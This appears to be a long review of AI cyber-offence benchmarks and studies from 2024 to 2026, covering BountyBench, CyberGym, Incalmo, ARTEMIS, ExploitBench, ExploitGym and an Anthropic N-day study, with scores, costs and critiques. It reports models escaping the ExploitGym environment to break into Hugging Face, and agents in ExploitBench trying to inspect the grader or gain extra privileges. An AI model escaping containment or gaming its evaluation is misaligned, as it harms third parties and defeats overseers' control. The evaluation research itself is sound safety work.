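Detect is the hardest to grade, because an agent may find any of several flaws. For BountyBench, the Stanford team runs the agent's attack on the vulnerable software and then on copies that each have one flaw repaired. If the attack works on the original but fails on a repaired copy, it must have used the flaw repaired in that copy. CVE-Bench's grader cannot identify which flaw an agent used. However, an agent that found a completely new flaw in BountyBench would usually get no credit unless its attack visibly damaged the system, because the team would have no copy with that flaw repaired.

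The team tested eight agents and gave each up to three attempts per task. Three of the agents ran in commercial coding tools, Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex CLI, and the other five used a custom scaffold adapted from Cybench.

| Scaffold | Model | Detect | Exploit | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.0% | 57.5% | 87.5% |
| Codex CLI | o3 | 12.5% | 47.5% | 90.0% |
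| Codex CLI | o4-mini | 5.0% | 32.5% | 90.0% |
| Custom | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.0% | 67.5% | 60.0% |
| Custom | GPT-4.1 | 0.0% | 55.0% | 50.0% |
| Custom | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.5% | 40.0% | 45.0% |
| Custom | o3 | 0.0% | 37.5% | 35.0% |
| Custom | DeepSeek-R1 | 2.5% | 37.5% | 50.0% |

Agents did far worse when they had to find the flaw themselves, consistent with the April 2024 result in which GPT-4's score fell from 87% to 7% without descriptions of the flaws. The Stanford team also tested agents that were told only the general type of flaw, and agents that were told both the type and the title of the bug report. Scores rose with each addition. As agents improve, the team can make the benchmark harder by giving them less information, which Cybench did not allow.

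The coding tools were much better at repairing flaws than at exploiting them, but this is weak evidence that AI favours defenders. The custom agents did not show this pattern, even with similar models. With o3, the Patch score rose from 35% in the custom scaffold to 90% in Codex CLI, which has tools for editing code. The o3 agent in Codex CLI also refused on safety grounds 14.1% of the time, which may have lowered its Exploit score. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that a patch can pass their tests without fully fixing the flaw.

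The paper reports that the agents completed Patch tasks worth $69,508 and Detect tasks worth $9,700, but these totals add up the awards of all eight agents, so a flaw that every agent repaired counts eight times. The best agent on Detect earned $3,720, and the best on Patch earned $14,422. Both amounts are well below the $30,485 bounty for the most valuable flaw, so apparently no agent found or repaired it. Bounties are also only what defenders paid for a report, which may be far less than the damage an attacker could do.

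Zhang and colleagues hoped that BountyBench would inform safety institutes and laboratories as Cybench had, but its uptake has been less visible. SaferAI used it alongside Cybench to estimate the harm from AI misuse, but OpenAI did not include it among the tests for its Codex models. One obstacle may be that adding a system or task can take tens of hours.

### CyberGym: more than a thousand flaws

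A benchmark with 40 tasks gives imprecise scores, and building each task by hand makes it hard to add more. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) avoided most of this manual work in *CyberGym* by using OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that continually feeds random inputs to open-source programs to make them crash. For each flaw, the service keeps an input that triggers it and checks when the developers have fixed it. From these records, the Berkeley team built 1,507 tasks across 188 projects, including widely used software for encryption, video and networking.

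In the main task, the agent receives a short description of a flaw and the program's source code from before the fix, and must produce an input that triggers the flaw. The grader runs the input on the program before and after the fix, with extra checks that stop the program when it misuses memory. The agent succeeds if its input crashes the old version but not the fixed one. BountyBench's Detect grading uses the same idea, but here it is applied automatically to many more flaws.

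In one successful run, GPT-4.1 searched the code for the part named in the description and found a sample image file. It then made its own malformed image. This failed to crash the program at first, so GPT-4.1 changed the image slightly until the program crashed.

In the benchmark's three other levels, the agent receives only the code, the code and a record of where the program crashed, or the code, that record and the developers' fix. GPT-4.1 triggered about 9% of the flaws in the main task but only 3.5% without a description.

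Claude Sonnet 4 had the best score on the full set, 17.9%. With this many tasks, the 95% interval is only about two percentage points either way, compared with about 13 for a score of 25% on CVE-Bench. On a random subset of 300 tasks, GPT-5 scored 7.7% with minimal reasoning and 22.0% with high reasoning. Testing it only with minimal reasoning would have understated its ability by almost two-thirds. These scores are for models from 2025 and are not estimates for current ones.

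The four scaffolds the team tried with GPT-4.1 scored similarly but solved different tasks. Together they solved 18.4% of the tasks, nearly twice as many as the best one alone. An attacker could run several scaffolds on the same target, so a score from one scaffold understates what someone with that model could achieve.

The Berkeley team found no statistically significant evidence that models did better on flaws published before their training data ended. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about the same on older flaws (11.9%) as on newer ones (12.5%), but GPT-4.1's score fell from 9.7% to 5.6%. The test included only 142 newer flaws, so it could easily have missed a real effect.

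### New flaws found with CyberGym

The agents also found flaws that nobody had reported. While trying to reproduce known flaws, they sometimes produced inputs that also crashed the fixed version of a program. These attempts counted as failures, but the team collected 759 of the inputs and ran them on the latest versions of the programs, where 35 still caused a crash. After removing duplicates, the team confirmed nine zero-day vulnerabilities, which had been in the software for an average of at least 969 days.

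The team then had GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 search the latest versions of 431 projects without any description. GPT-4.1 found seven zero-days and GPT-5 found 22, with four in common, which brought the total to 34. The Frontier Model Forum's director gave Congress an earlier count of 15, which did not include GPT-5's discoveries.

These flaws were zero-days in the strict sense, unlike the published flaws in the Illinois group's June 2024 paper. GPT-5 found about one for every 20 projects, even though Google's service had already been testing the same software automatically. The model that scored higher on the benchmark also found more new flaws. This is some evidence that the benchmark measures a useful skill, though the comparison covers only two models.

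After triggering a crash, an attacker usually still has to turn it into control of the program. Wang and colleagues left that step to future work, and a later benchmark, ExploitGym, tests it. CyberGym also covers mainly memory errors in C and C++ programs, so it complements rather than replaces CVE-Bench, which covers web flaws.

Some of the unexpected crashes revealed a fault in the benchmark. In 18 cases, the developers' fix had not completely removed the flaw, so the grader could reject a correct answer because the "fixed" program still crashed. The team replaced these programs with properly fixed versions, which can change a score by at most 1.2 percentage points because only 18 of 1,507 tasks are affected. Poor task descriptions may matter more. The team used GPT-4.1 to filter out poor ones, and a human check of 300 tasks found that 96% had good enough descriptions. If the same rate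 holds for the full set, about 60 tasks have inadequate descriptions.

Wang and colleagues say that developers have used CyberGym in system cards for Claude, Kimi and GLM, and they cite four Anthropic documents. This is evidence that Anthropic has adopted the benchmark but, as with Cybench, a published score does not show that the benchmark affected a safety decision. Its use by the developers of Kimi and GLM, two Chinese model families, shows that a public benchmark can spread well beyond the American companies that made the early safety commitments.

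In June 2026, members of the same group extended the benchmark with *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026). Its 920 tasks, built from 139 projects, require an agent to find a flaw, produce an input that triggers it and repair the code. The tasks cover much the same stages as BountyBench but on a far larger scale, because AI agents helped build them.

### How aims and funding had changed since 2023

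Most of the 2023 researchers wanted to build tools for penetration testers, while the 2025 groups mainly wanted to measure what AI agents could do and expected governments and laboratories to use the results. Zhu and colleagues called for better ways of evaluating and regulating agents. Zhang and colleagues wanted to guide policy, and argued that regulators need evidence before they act. Wang and colleagues hoped to contribute to AI safety, but also presented CyberGym as a way to find and fix flaws, which is closer to what the 2023 researchers wanted.

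Open Philanthropy, which had already funded Cybench and some of the Illinois group's work, supported CVE-Bench, BountyBench and the audit of benchmarks. Schmidt Sciences also helped fund CVE-Bench. CyberGym's acknowledgements list only the US National Science Foundation, which had supported InterCode in 2023. The Berkeley team spent more than $40,000 on access to commercial models, a large sum for a university group, and the paper does not specify who paid.

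CyberGym attracted laboratories' interest with no acknowledged funding from an AI-safety foundation. The academic contribution to CVE-Bench is harder to separate from that of the wider AI-safety community. The research group chose the design and did the work, but a foundation already concerned about AI risk helped pay for it and a government testing institute contributed to it.

None of the three benchmark papers lists an employee of an AI laboratory as an author, although five of CVE-Bench's authors give no affiliation. The audit's authors included staff from Amazon, which develops its own models, and AISI, which tests companies' models. By mid-2025, some of the people who ran official tests were therefore also helping academics decide what makes a good test.

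## Agents in test networks, 2024–2026

CVE-Bench, BountyBench and CyberGym test whether an agent can exploit individual flaws, but attackers who want a company's data usually have to get through several machines. Researchers began testing agents on small networks in 2024, and the results depended heavily on the software around the model. In 2025, a system from Carnegie Mellon University reached its goal in 37 of 40 test networks, while the same model with an ordinary terminal did so in three. The Carnegie Mellon system found nothing when a Stanford-led team tried it on a real university network. Official testers also built networks, and in April 2026 a model completed the UK AI Security Institute's 32-step network for the first time.

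### Why a network is harder than a single flaw

The 2017 theft of personal data from Equifax, a US credit-reporting company, shows how much work remains after the first exploit. *Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) describes how the attackers broke into two web servers through a flaw that had been public for two months. On one server, they found passwords stored as plain text, which they used to get into database servers and copy data from 48 databases.

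An agent repeating that attack would have to find machines it cannot see at first, because a firewall may hide the databases from everything except the web servers. It would have to recognise that a password found on one machine works on another, perhaps dozens of steps after reading it. It would also have to remember which machines it controls and find a route to get the data out.

Errors matter more in a long attack. If an agent has a 95% chance of completing each step of a 32-step attack, and any failure ends the attack, it finishes about 19% of the time (0.95³²). If it can notice a failure and try the step once more, its chance per step rises to 99.75% (1 − 0.05²), and it finishes about 92% of the time. This assumes that the second try is independent of the first. In practice, agents often repeat the same mistake, and a failed attempt can lock an account or crash a machine.

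Some of these errors already occur on a single machine. In *APT-Agent*, Li, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026) name two main obstacles: models lose track of earlier findings and invent attack tools that don't exist. Their agent checks each tool the model names against a list of 3,253 real Metasploit modules and keeps a short log of what has failed. It had an 84% success rate against seven services on a practice machine, compared with 19% for PentestGPT.

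### AutoAttacker and the steps after a break-in

In March 2024, researchers from the University of California, Irvine, and Microsoft tested whether a model could do the work that follows a first break-in. *AutoAttacker* (Xu, Stokes and colleagues, 2024) set 14 tasks, ranging from writing a file to deploying ransomware, on a small virtual network with five Windows and Linux targets. In one task, the agent had to use login data stolen from a Windows computer to enter the server that managed the network. For tasks that follow a break-in, the agent started with control of one machine. The interim international safety report later cited the paper.

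Xu and colleagues ran each task three times and gave the agent up to 30 turns. GPT-4 succeeded in 41 of 42 runs when they set its answers to vary as little as possible, and in 39 of 42 at each of two more random settings. They claim a perfect score for the least random setting, but their table shows one failure. GPT-3.5 succeeded in five or six of 42 runs, depending on the setting, and two Llama 2 models never succeeded. The eight tasks with listed prices each cost between $0.45 and $4.04 in model fees.

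The conditions were easy because the researchers had made the targets insecure, for example by turning off antivirus software, and the agent worked from detailed instructions in the main test. They also gave it a memory of earlier successes. With this memory, it completed the ransomware task from a brief instruction in seven exchanges with the model, at a cost of $1.70. With detailed instructions and no memory, the task took 17 exchanges and cost $4.04. With neither, the agent failed all three times. To fill the memory for this task, the agent first had to complete seven others, at a listed cost of $8.23, so the saving depends on reusing the memory.

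Xu and colleagues wanted a tool for penetration testers but worried about misuse. They expected models to turn attacks on organisations from rare events led by experts into frequent automated ones. They also discussed the risk of an AI system "escaping from the box", or getting out of human control, and said they had considered this when designing their isolated network. None of the 2023 hacking papers had raised that risk.

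Five of AutoAttacker's eight authors worked at Microsoft. The ethics reviewers, apparently Microsoft's, allowed the study because the organisation needed to know what models could do against networks like its own. AutoAttacker therefore resulted partly from industry's existing concern about hacking agents, and can't be treated simply as outside academic work that influenced that concern.

### How Incalmo divides the work

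Singer and colleagues first tried existing systems on ten networks, each with more machines than AutoAttacker's. PentestGPT stopped after at most six commands. The best was a simple agent with a terminal and a prompt written with an expert at a leading AI company, but it made progress in only two of the ten networks. Depending on the model and network, 47% to 90% of the tasks this agent tried were irrelevant to the attack, and it carried out 6% to 41% of the relevant tasks incorrectly. It also filled its memory with useless output, such as more than 30,000 characters of file names from one command.

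Incalmo deals with these problems by taking most of the technical work away from the model:

1. The model reads the goal and a description of five actions: scan a network, search a machine for information, move to another machine, gain higher privileges, and copy data out.
2. It writes a short program that requests one or more of these actions, such as scanning every network visible from outside.
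3. Ordinary software carries out each action. To move to another machine, for example, the software looks for known flaws there and runs a matching exploit from a library.
4. The software stores the results in a database of machines, logins and connections. The model can query the database when it needs a fact, and another program suggests possible routes to a target.
5. The model chooses the next action. This continues until it declares the attack finished or time runs out.

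In a re-creation of the Equifax attack, the model first chose a web server that gave it no route further into the network. It then tried the other server and requested a search, which returned stored passwords. It used these to attack the databases, and the software determined how to copy the data out through a web server.

The team built 40 networks of 22 to 50 machines. It designed ten by hand, drawing on real attacks and earlier research, and had a program generate the other 30. The agent had to steal data or gain full control of key machines within 75 minutes. It succeeded in a network if it captured at least one key asset in at least one of five attempts. The paper first appeared in January 2025, but the results come from a later revision with newer models. With Claude Sonnet 4, Incalmo succeeded in 37 networks and the terminal agent in three.

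Allowing five attempts per network did little to inflate Incalmo's score, since it succeeded every time in 28 of the 40 networks. Counting the capture of one asset as success was more generous, because the networks contained between two and 48 assets. Over five attempts, Incalmo captured all the assets in nine networks and at least half in 21. The terminal agent never captured more than 24% of a network's assets. Incalmo's successful attacks took 12 to 54 minutes and cost at most $15 each in model fees.

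In the three networks where Incalmo failed, it needed to scan once from outside and again from inside. Singer and colleagues concluded that the system did not seem to understand that a scan's results could depend on where it was run.

### Does success measure the model or the tool?

The choice of model made fairly little difference to Incalmo's results. Singer and colleagues ran it with ten models on ten of the networks, and each model succeeded in six to nine of them. Even small models such as Claude 3.5 Haiku did better with Incalmo than larger models did with a terminal.

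Changing the tool had a much larger effect. When the researchers replaced the five actions with 19 narrower ones, such as reading a file, none of the ten models succeeded in any network. When they kept the five actions but removed access to the database and the route finder, the model succeeded in one to five fewer networks.

The researchers also had Claude 3.5 Sonnet carry out the actions as well as plan them. It failed in all three networks they tried. It did better when it carried out only one of the actions and software handled the rest, and it succeeded in all three networks when that action was moving between machines. So the model had some of the necessary skills but could not combine them reliably.

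Most of the technical skill behind the 37 successes therefore came from the tool. The model chose what to do next, and the experiments don't establish how hard those choices were. Caldera, an older attack program without a language model, failed on the same ten networks, but it also lacked Incalmo's actions. A more direct test of the model's contribution would replace it with a fixed rule, such as scanning everything, attacking whatever looks vulnerable and repeating, and compare the results.

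The same team built both the networks and Incalmo's library of exploits. The 37 successes show that the system could navigate unfamiliar layouts, but they are weak evidence of how it would handle flaws outside its library.

A risk assessment should still take the higher score into account, because Singer and colleagues published Incalmo's code and outsiders can use it.

### A simulated company network

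In *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?* (2025), Happe and Cito had the model write the commands itself. They used a public training network of five Windows servers, with simulated users whose activity an attacker can exploit. The agent started inside the network, as testers do when a client wants to know what would happen after a break-in. OpenAI's o1 kept the plan in a task tree like PentestGPT's, and GPT-4o wrote and ran the commands.

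Happe and Cito counted an account as compromised only if the agent had its password or could otherwise use its login data. In six two-hour runs, the agent compromised one to three accounts per run and five different accounts overall. The runs ended with an average of 6.5 promising leads that the agent had not followed. The usual goal of this kind of penetration test is administrator control of the whole network, so taking over one ordinary account is only partial success.

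About 36% of the agent's commands were invalid. One password-cracking program failed 94% of the time because the agent gave it bad input. The agent still made progress in every run, because it could read error messages and try something else. Unlike Incalmo, it had no reliable software to fall back on, so its results depended more on the model.

The model also did things that ordinary scanners do not. It read documents on shared drives and recognised a password inside a script. It identified the usernames as coming from *Game of Thrones* and suggested passwords to match, but it missed another password in a letter between two of the characters. The network is public, so solutions could have been in the models' training data. Happe and Cito looked for signs of this, such as the agent using a password it had not yet discovered, and found none.

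Happe and Cito's six runs cost $138.93 in total, an average of $23.16 each. They give a cost of $17.47 per compromised account, which is the average of the six runs' separate figures. Dividing the total cost by all 11 compromises gives $12.63, and dividing it by the five different accounts gives $27.79. They compare their figure with the $100 to $300 an hour that testing companies charge. However, no human attacked the network for comparison, and the researchers had given the agent a list of likely usernames and advice on using some of its tools.

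A replication report for the published study, Happe and Cito's *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?* (2026), lists five model configurations, adding models from DeepSeek, Google and Alibaba to OpenAI's. According to the report, they still wanted their research to make testing affordable for small companies and charities, but also to alert AI companies to what their models could do, so that future models would have safeguards against abuse.

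### Agents and professionals on a live network

In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) moved from practice networks to one in daily use, a large university's computer-science network with about 8,000 machines. They paid ten security professionals $2,000 each and asked them to spend at least ten hours looking for flaws. They also ran several existing agents and a new one, ARTEMIS. The group came mainly from Stanford and included members of the Cybench team.

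In ARTEMIS, a supervising model starts a helper for each promising target and writes the helper's instructions. A separate module tries to reproduce each finding before submitting it. Up to eight helpers worked at once. The system ran for 16 hours, but the researchers counted only the first ten hours when comparing it with people.

Each valid finding earned points for difficulty and severity. For difficulty, a participant who exploited a flaw received *D* + *E* points, and one who only confirmed it received *D* − 0.2*E*, where *D* is the difficulty of finding the flaw and *E* is the difficulty of exploiting it. Severity added one to eight points.

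One version of ARTEMIS, which used several models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, came second with a score of 95.2, behind a professional who scored 111.4. Nine of the 11 findings it submitted were valid. Ranked only by number of valid findings, it would have come third, behind two professionals with 13 each, so its high position does not depend entirely on the scoring formula.

The other version of ARTEMIS used only GPT-5 and scored 53.2, ahead of five of the ten professionals. GPT-5 scored 38.6 when running in OpenAI's Codex and 19.4 in the Cybench agent. On Cybench's puzzles, GPT-5 had scored 48.6% in ARTEMIS and 45.9% in the Cybench agent. A scaffold that barely helps with puzzles may therefore help a great deal on a network, where the agent must manage many targets for hours. But the network scores come from single runs, so luck may explain part of the gap.

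Incalmo, also with GPT-5, stalled early in its exploration and found nothing. Lin and colleagues blamed its rigid task plan. One run is not enough to establish how often Incalmo would fail, but the result suggests that its 37 successes in test networks depended on conditions absent from the real network. Claude Code and another agent also found nothing because their models refused the task, although the same models did not refuse when ARTEMIS used them.

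ARTEMIS's strengths and weaknesses came partly from working in a terminal. It exploited an old server that the professionals had given up on because their browsers would not load its page. But it missed a serious flaw that 80% of the professionals found, because exploiting it required a graphical interface. It also sometimes mistook a failed login for a successful one.

The researchers then gave ARTEMIS hints about four flaws that people had found and it had missed. It found each of them at least once, so the researchers concluded that its main difficulty was noticing flaws rather than exploiting them.

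Lin and colleagues summarise the cost as $18 an hour for certain versions of ARTEMIS, compared with an average of $60 for a professional. The $18 version used only GPT-5 and came seventh. The version that came second cost $59 an hour. Neither version's cost includes the time of the researcher who watched each session.

| Study | Targets | Models | What counted as success | Result | Model fees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
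| Xu and colleagues | 5 systems | GPT-4 | Completing a set task | 41 of 42 runs | $0.45 to $4.04 per task |
| Singer and colleagues | 40 networks of 22 to 50 machines | Claude Sonnet 4 | One key asset in five attempts | 37 of 40 networks | Up to $15 per attempt |
| Happe and Cito | 5 servers | o1 and GPT-4o | Compromising an account | 1 to 3 accounts per run | $23.16 per run |
| Lin and colleagues | About 8,000 machines | Several | Valid flaws, weighted by difficulty and severity | Second place, with 9 valid flaws | $944 for 16 hours |

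The university study is the most realistic of the four, but it did not test whether an agent could avoid detection. The IT staff knew about the study and approved suspicious actions they would normally have blocked. Participants also received student accounts, so they did not have to break in from outside.

An unrestricted gift from OpenAI and a Stanford seed grant supported the work, which could inform OpenAI's own tests.

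### Nineteen models and 300 servers

A much larger test in June 2026 used simpler targets again. According to Tech Times' *AI Hacking Agents Reach 69.3% in New Test* (2026), an academic paper dated 11 June compared 19 models on 300 purpose-built servers. Each agent had general security tools but no advance knowledge of its target. The researchers placed one secure service beside a vulnerable one on easier servers and used three secure services as distractions on harder ones.

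Success rates ranged from 10.7% to 69.3%, or about 32 to 208 of the 300 servers. With so many targets, chance cannot explain a gap that wide. Models with better general abilities also tended to be better at breaking in, even without special training in hacking.

The test covered finding and exploiting a weak service, but not moving from one machine to another. The 69.3% is therefore not comparable with Incalmo's 37 out of 40, and it does not estimate how many real companies an agent could break into. Tech Times warned that real networks differ from the test network and cited another benchmark, CAIBench, on which models scored about 70% on questions about security but only 20% to 40% in multi-step scenarios.

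### Links with Anthropic and the UK institute

The clearest link between these academic networks and a laboratory's tests is Anthropic's work with Carnegie Mellon on network tests, which appear in Anthropic's system cards. Keane Lucas of Anthropic is also the second author of *Incalmo*. These ties are better evidence of a shared method than a citation would be, but Lucas's part in the research makes it hard to tell whether the research influenced Anthropic or Anthropic influenced the research.

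Anthropic's safety policy already included a sample task on a test network in 2023, before *Incalmo* came out, so the collaboration cannot have introduced the company to this kind of test. It could have given Anthropic better networks and a way to separate a model's planning from its technical skill.

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps of the UK AI Security Institute's test network. This was a stricter standard than the one applied to Incalmo, which had to capture only one asset. The network had no defenders, so the result is limited evidence of how the model would perform against well-protected companies, but the model had evidently overcome much of the difficulty with long attacks that researchers had described since 2023.

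It is less clear whether the institute borrowed from academic designs. It wanted its tests to resemble real attacks, and it could have had that idea without reading academic work. Singer and colleagues also based some of their networks on real attacks, so similarities between the designs are weak evidence of borrowing.

Official testers also influenced university research. The institute publishes Inspect, free software for running tests on AI models, and academics have used it for their own studies of hacking agents. This saves them from writing software to run each task and record the result, and may make their tests resemble the institute's. Singer and colleagues noted that government agencies and leading laboratories were already testing models for other hacking skills, and offered their networks as a way to extend that work.

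## Exploit-writing tests and the Hugging Face breach, 2026

In May 2026, academics released ExploitBench and ExploitGym, two benchmarks that test whether an agent can turn a known flaw into a working attack. They separated models that older tests could no longer rank, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview came first on both. AI laboratories were more involved than in the 2025 benchmarks. They supplied restricted models, ran some of the tests and employed seven of ExploitGym's 16 authors. In July, OpenAI was running ExploitGym on its own models when they escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The breach showed that OpenAI was using an academic benchmark on its most capable models, but not that academics had led OpenAI to test for hacking.

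### What the older benchmarks could not measure

*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic post, explains that no public exploit benchmark was hard enough for Mythos Preview when the company announced the model in April. Cybench was also too easy, since the model had solved every task Anthropic ran. Anthropic instead had Mythos Preview look for unknown flaws in real software and write exploits for them, which demonstrated its ability but gave no score to compare with other models.

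CyberGym counts a task as solved when the agent makes the vulnerable program crash, but a crash usually just stops the program. To take control, an attacker has to use the error to read and change the program's memory, get around its defences, and make it run the attacker's code. In *ExploitGym*, Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026) point out that the benchmarks that did require exploits, such as CVE-Bench and BountyBench, had at most 200 tasks. None of them covered browsers or operating-system kernels.

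Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners, and one of its main reasons was the model's skill at writing exploits. Both new benchmarks came out after that decision, so their scores could at most confirm it.

### ExploitBench's graded scale

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) bases its tasks on 41 published flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript in web pages. Google offers $10,000 for the first working exploit of each flaw, so the tasks resemble paid professional work. Lee and Brumley work at Carnegie Mellon University, and Brumley also works at Bugcrowd, a security company.

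The agent receives the vulnerable source code, a short description and the developers' patch. It has 300 turns, each consisting of one round of reasoning and one use of a tool. Lee and Brumley preferred this to a time limit because some companies' models respond much more slowly than others. The grader checks for 16 capabilities, which fall into five groups:

- The agent reaches the faulty code.
- It triggers the flaw, so that the vulnerable version behaves differently from the patched one.
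- It reads or changes memory inside V8's sandbox, a walled-off area that holds a web page's objects.
- It reads or changes memory outside the sandbox.
- It takes control of what the program does next and, finally, runs code of its own.

The table gives the number of flaws on which each model got that far in at least one of three runs. All nine models in the study reached the faulty code on at least 38 of the 41 flaws.

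| Model | Triggered the flaw | Memory inside the sandbox | Memory outside the sandbox | Ran its own code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Scoring only whether the agent ran its own code would have given four of these models a zero, while scoring only whether it triggered the flaw would have made Mythos Preview look only moderately better than GPT-5.5. Mythos Preview had 18 successes in 41, which gives a 95% interval of about 30% to 59% for its success rate. The interval for a model with no successes is 0% to 9%, so chance cannot explain the gap.

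GPT-5.5 ran its own code by exploiting one flaw when Lee and Brumley used OpenAI's Codex tool instead of their standard scaffold. It had already completed every step but the last on that flaw without Codex, so the tool's main benefit was cutting the average cost per run from $51 to $10.

The flaws and some write-ups were public, so the models may have seen solutions in training. To prevent copying, the grader runs each exploit three times with different memory layouts and secret values. It rejected 429 submissions that relied on fixed memory addresses. Lee and Brumley acknowledge they cannot rule out memorisation entirely. They think the models did recall general techniques, much as human experts do.

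A check of 615 runs for cheating also found 19 cases in which agents had tried to inspect the grader or gain extra privileges on the test machine. The restrictions held, and none of these attempts earned credit.

### ExploitGym's 898 tasks

ExploitGym is a larger test with a simpler measure of success. It contains 520 flaws in ordinary programs, 185 in V8, and 193 in the Linux kernel, the core of that operating system. The agent receives the source code, a description, and an input that triggers the flaw. It must run code with privileges it should not have and use them to retrieve a secret flag. Each agent had one two-hour attempt per task.

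Capturing a flag does not count as a success by itself, because the agent may have used an easier flaw in the same software. An AI judge therefore checks the record of the run to see which flaw the agent exploited. Mythos Preview captured 226 flags, 157 of them through the intended flaw, while GPT-5.5 captured 210, 120 of them through the intended flaw. CVE-Bench had allowed agents to use other flaws. Wang and colleagues excluded such captures from the main score but considered them important evidence, because the agents were finding flaws that nobody had pointed out to them.

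| Model | Successes | Ordinary programs | V8 | Linux kernel | Successes with defences on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 107 | 38 | 12 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 71 | 27 | 22 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 38 | 15 | 1 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 12 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 10 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The main scores come from tests on software with standard defences switched off. When the team repeated the successful tasks with the defences on, Mythos Preview's total fell from 17% of the benchmark to 5%. The lower figure is better for judging the danger to well-maintained systems.

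The defences also help explain why GPT-5.5 looks so much closer to Mythos Preview here than on ExploitBench. Without them, GPT-5.5 exploited 27 V8 flaws and Mythos Preview exploited 38. With them, the figures were 3 and 17, which is more like the gap on ExploitBench, where the defences are always on. GPT-5.5 did better than Mythos Preview on the Linux kernel in both settings.

The two models were tested under slightly different conditions. Mythos Preview had an extra file of instructions, although Cheng and colleagues write that all models received identical prompts. Anthropic ran the Mythos Preview trials, and only a Claude-based judge assessed them, whereas two judges assessed most other models. Human experts checked 58 judgements and found that the Claude judge had made two mistakes, both times giving credit for an unrelated flaw, while the other judge, based on GPT-5.5, had made none.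 The experts counted 28 of the 58 cases as unrelated, so the Claude judge's error rate on those was about 7%. At that rate, about five of Mythos Preview's 157 successes would be wrong, too few to change the ranking.

Other features of the test lower scores. With six hours per task, Mythos Preview reached 204 successes, according to Berkeley RDI's newsletter *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026). Some of the flaws may be impossible to exploit, so a score of 100% is probably unattainable. Models also refused some tasks on safety grounds, and GPT-5.4 did so 36 times.

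The team had special access that removed companies' safeguards. When it switched OpenAI's normal filters back on, GPT-5.5 made no progress on any exploit, and the filters blocked 88.2% of runs before the agent had used any tools. The team used its ordinary prompts for this check and did not report trying to get around the filters, which a determined attacker would do.

AI-risk organisations soon discussed both benchmarks. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter article *ExploitGym and ExploitBench* treats exploit-writing as one of the few remaining barriers to widespread automated attacks. That claim goes beyond the results, because neither benchmark tests whether an agent can choose targets, deliver an exploit or avoid detection. But the article also says that publicly available models can exploit only a small fraction of known flaws. Most documents citing the 2024 papers left out limits of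 this kind.

### Anthropic's N-day study and the 2024 test

In June, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) studied how well a model can exploit one-day vulnerabilities, which they call N-days, in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*. The Illinois group had asked much the same question in its April 2024 paper. Developers' patches can help attackers, because comparing the old and new versions of a program reveals what was wrong. The Anthropic team tested how much of that work its models could do.

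One test used 18 security patches for Firefox's JavaScript engine. The model received the patch, a severity rating, and builds of the engine from before and after the fix, but not the official advisory or the original reporter's example. It first had to crash the old build but not the new one. In a second stage, it started from a successful crash and had to write an exploit that read a secret file on the old build but not on the new one. Mythos Preview crashed the engine for 14 patches and wrote exploits for eight. Claude Opus 4.8 crashed it for 11 and wrote exploits for two.

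The other test used 21 flaws in the Windows kernel. Microsoft does not publish the kernel's source code, so the model worked from the compiled files, an automatic reconstruction of the code and a list of what the patch had changed. In this test it did receive the public advisory. Mythos Preview crashed the system with 18 of the flaws and used eight to go from an ordinary account to full control. None of the other models gained full control.

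The study avoids some of the weaknesses of the 2024 test but not others.

| Question about the 2024 test | Firefox test | Windows test |
|---|---|---|
| Could the agent look up an exploit online? | No | No |
| Did it receive the official description? | No, but it received the patch | Yes, along with the patched files |
| Were the flaws newer than the training data? | Not stated | Yes |
| How did the researchers confirm success? | Automatic check on both builds | Automatic check on a fresh machine and an AI reviewer |
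| Did they compare the agent with people or ordinary tools? | No | No |
| How many flaws did they use? | 18 | 21 |

Removing internet access answers Chris Rohlf's most important objection, that GPT-4 might have been running exploits it found online. The Windows test is close to the experiment missing in 2024, in which the agent has a description of the flaw but cannot search the web. The targets are also much harder than the web applications that made up most of the Illinois set. However, a patch points to the faulty code, so the results are little evidence of how well the models could find flaws without one.

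The samples are still small. Eight successes in 18 give a 95% interval of about 25% to 66%, and eight in 21 give 21% to 59%. Each flaw got three attempts and, as in 2024, counted as exploited if any of them worked. The team measured consistency only for the Firefox crashes, not for finished exploits. Mythos Preview succeeded in all 50 crash trials on seven of the 18 flaws.

The Windows exploits cost $15,700 in model fees, or almost $2,000 each. In 2024, the Illinois group had estimated its cost at $8.80 per successful exploit, but its targets were far easier.

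Xiao and colleagues conclude that one person with no special expertise could turn a month's patches into exploits in an afternoon, but their study did not test this. Security researchers at Anthropic built the test software, and the eight Firefox exploits took about 12 hours. For more than half of the patches, Mythos Preview failed to produce an exploit. The interim international safety report made a similar unsupported inference about a "novice hacker" in 2024.

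The text of Anthropic's study does not mention the Illinois work. Anthropic describes the study as a continuation of its research on unknown flaws, and the Firefox test reuses software from an earlier project with Mozilla, Firefox's developer. Attackers were studying patches long before language models existed, so Anthropic could easily have come to the question independently. The similarity between the studies is therefore weak evidence that one led to the other.

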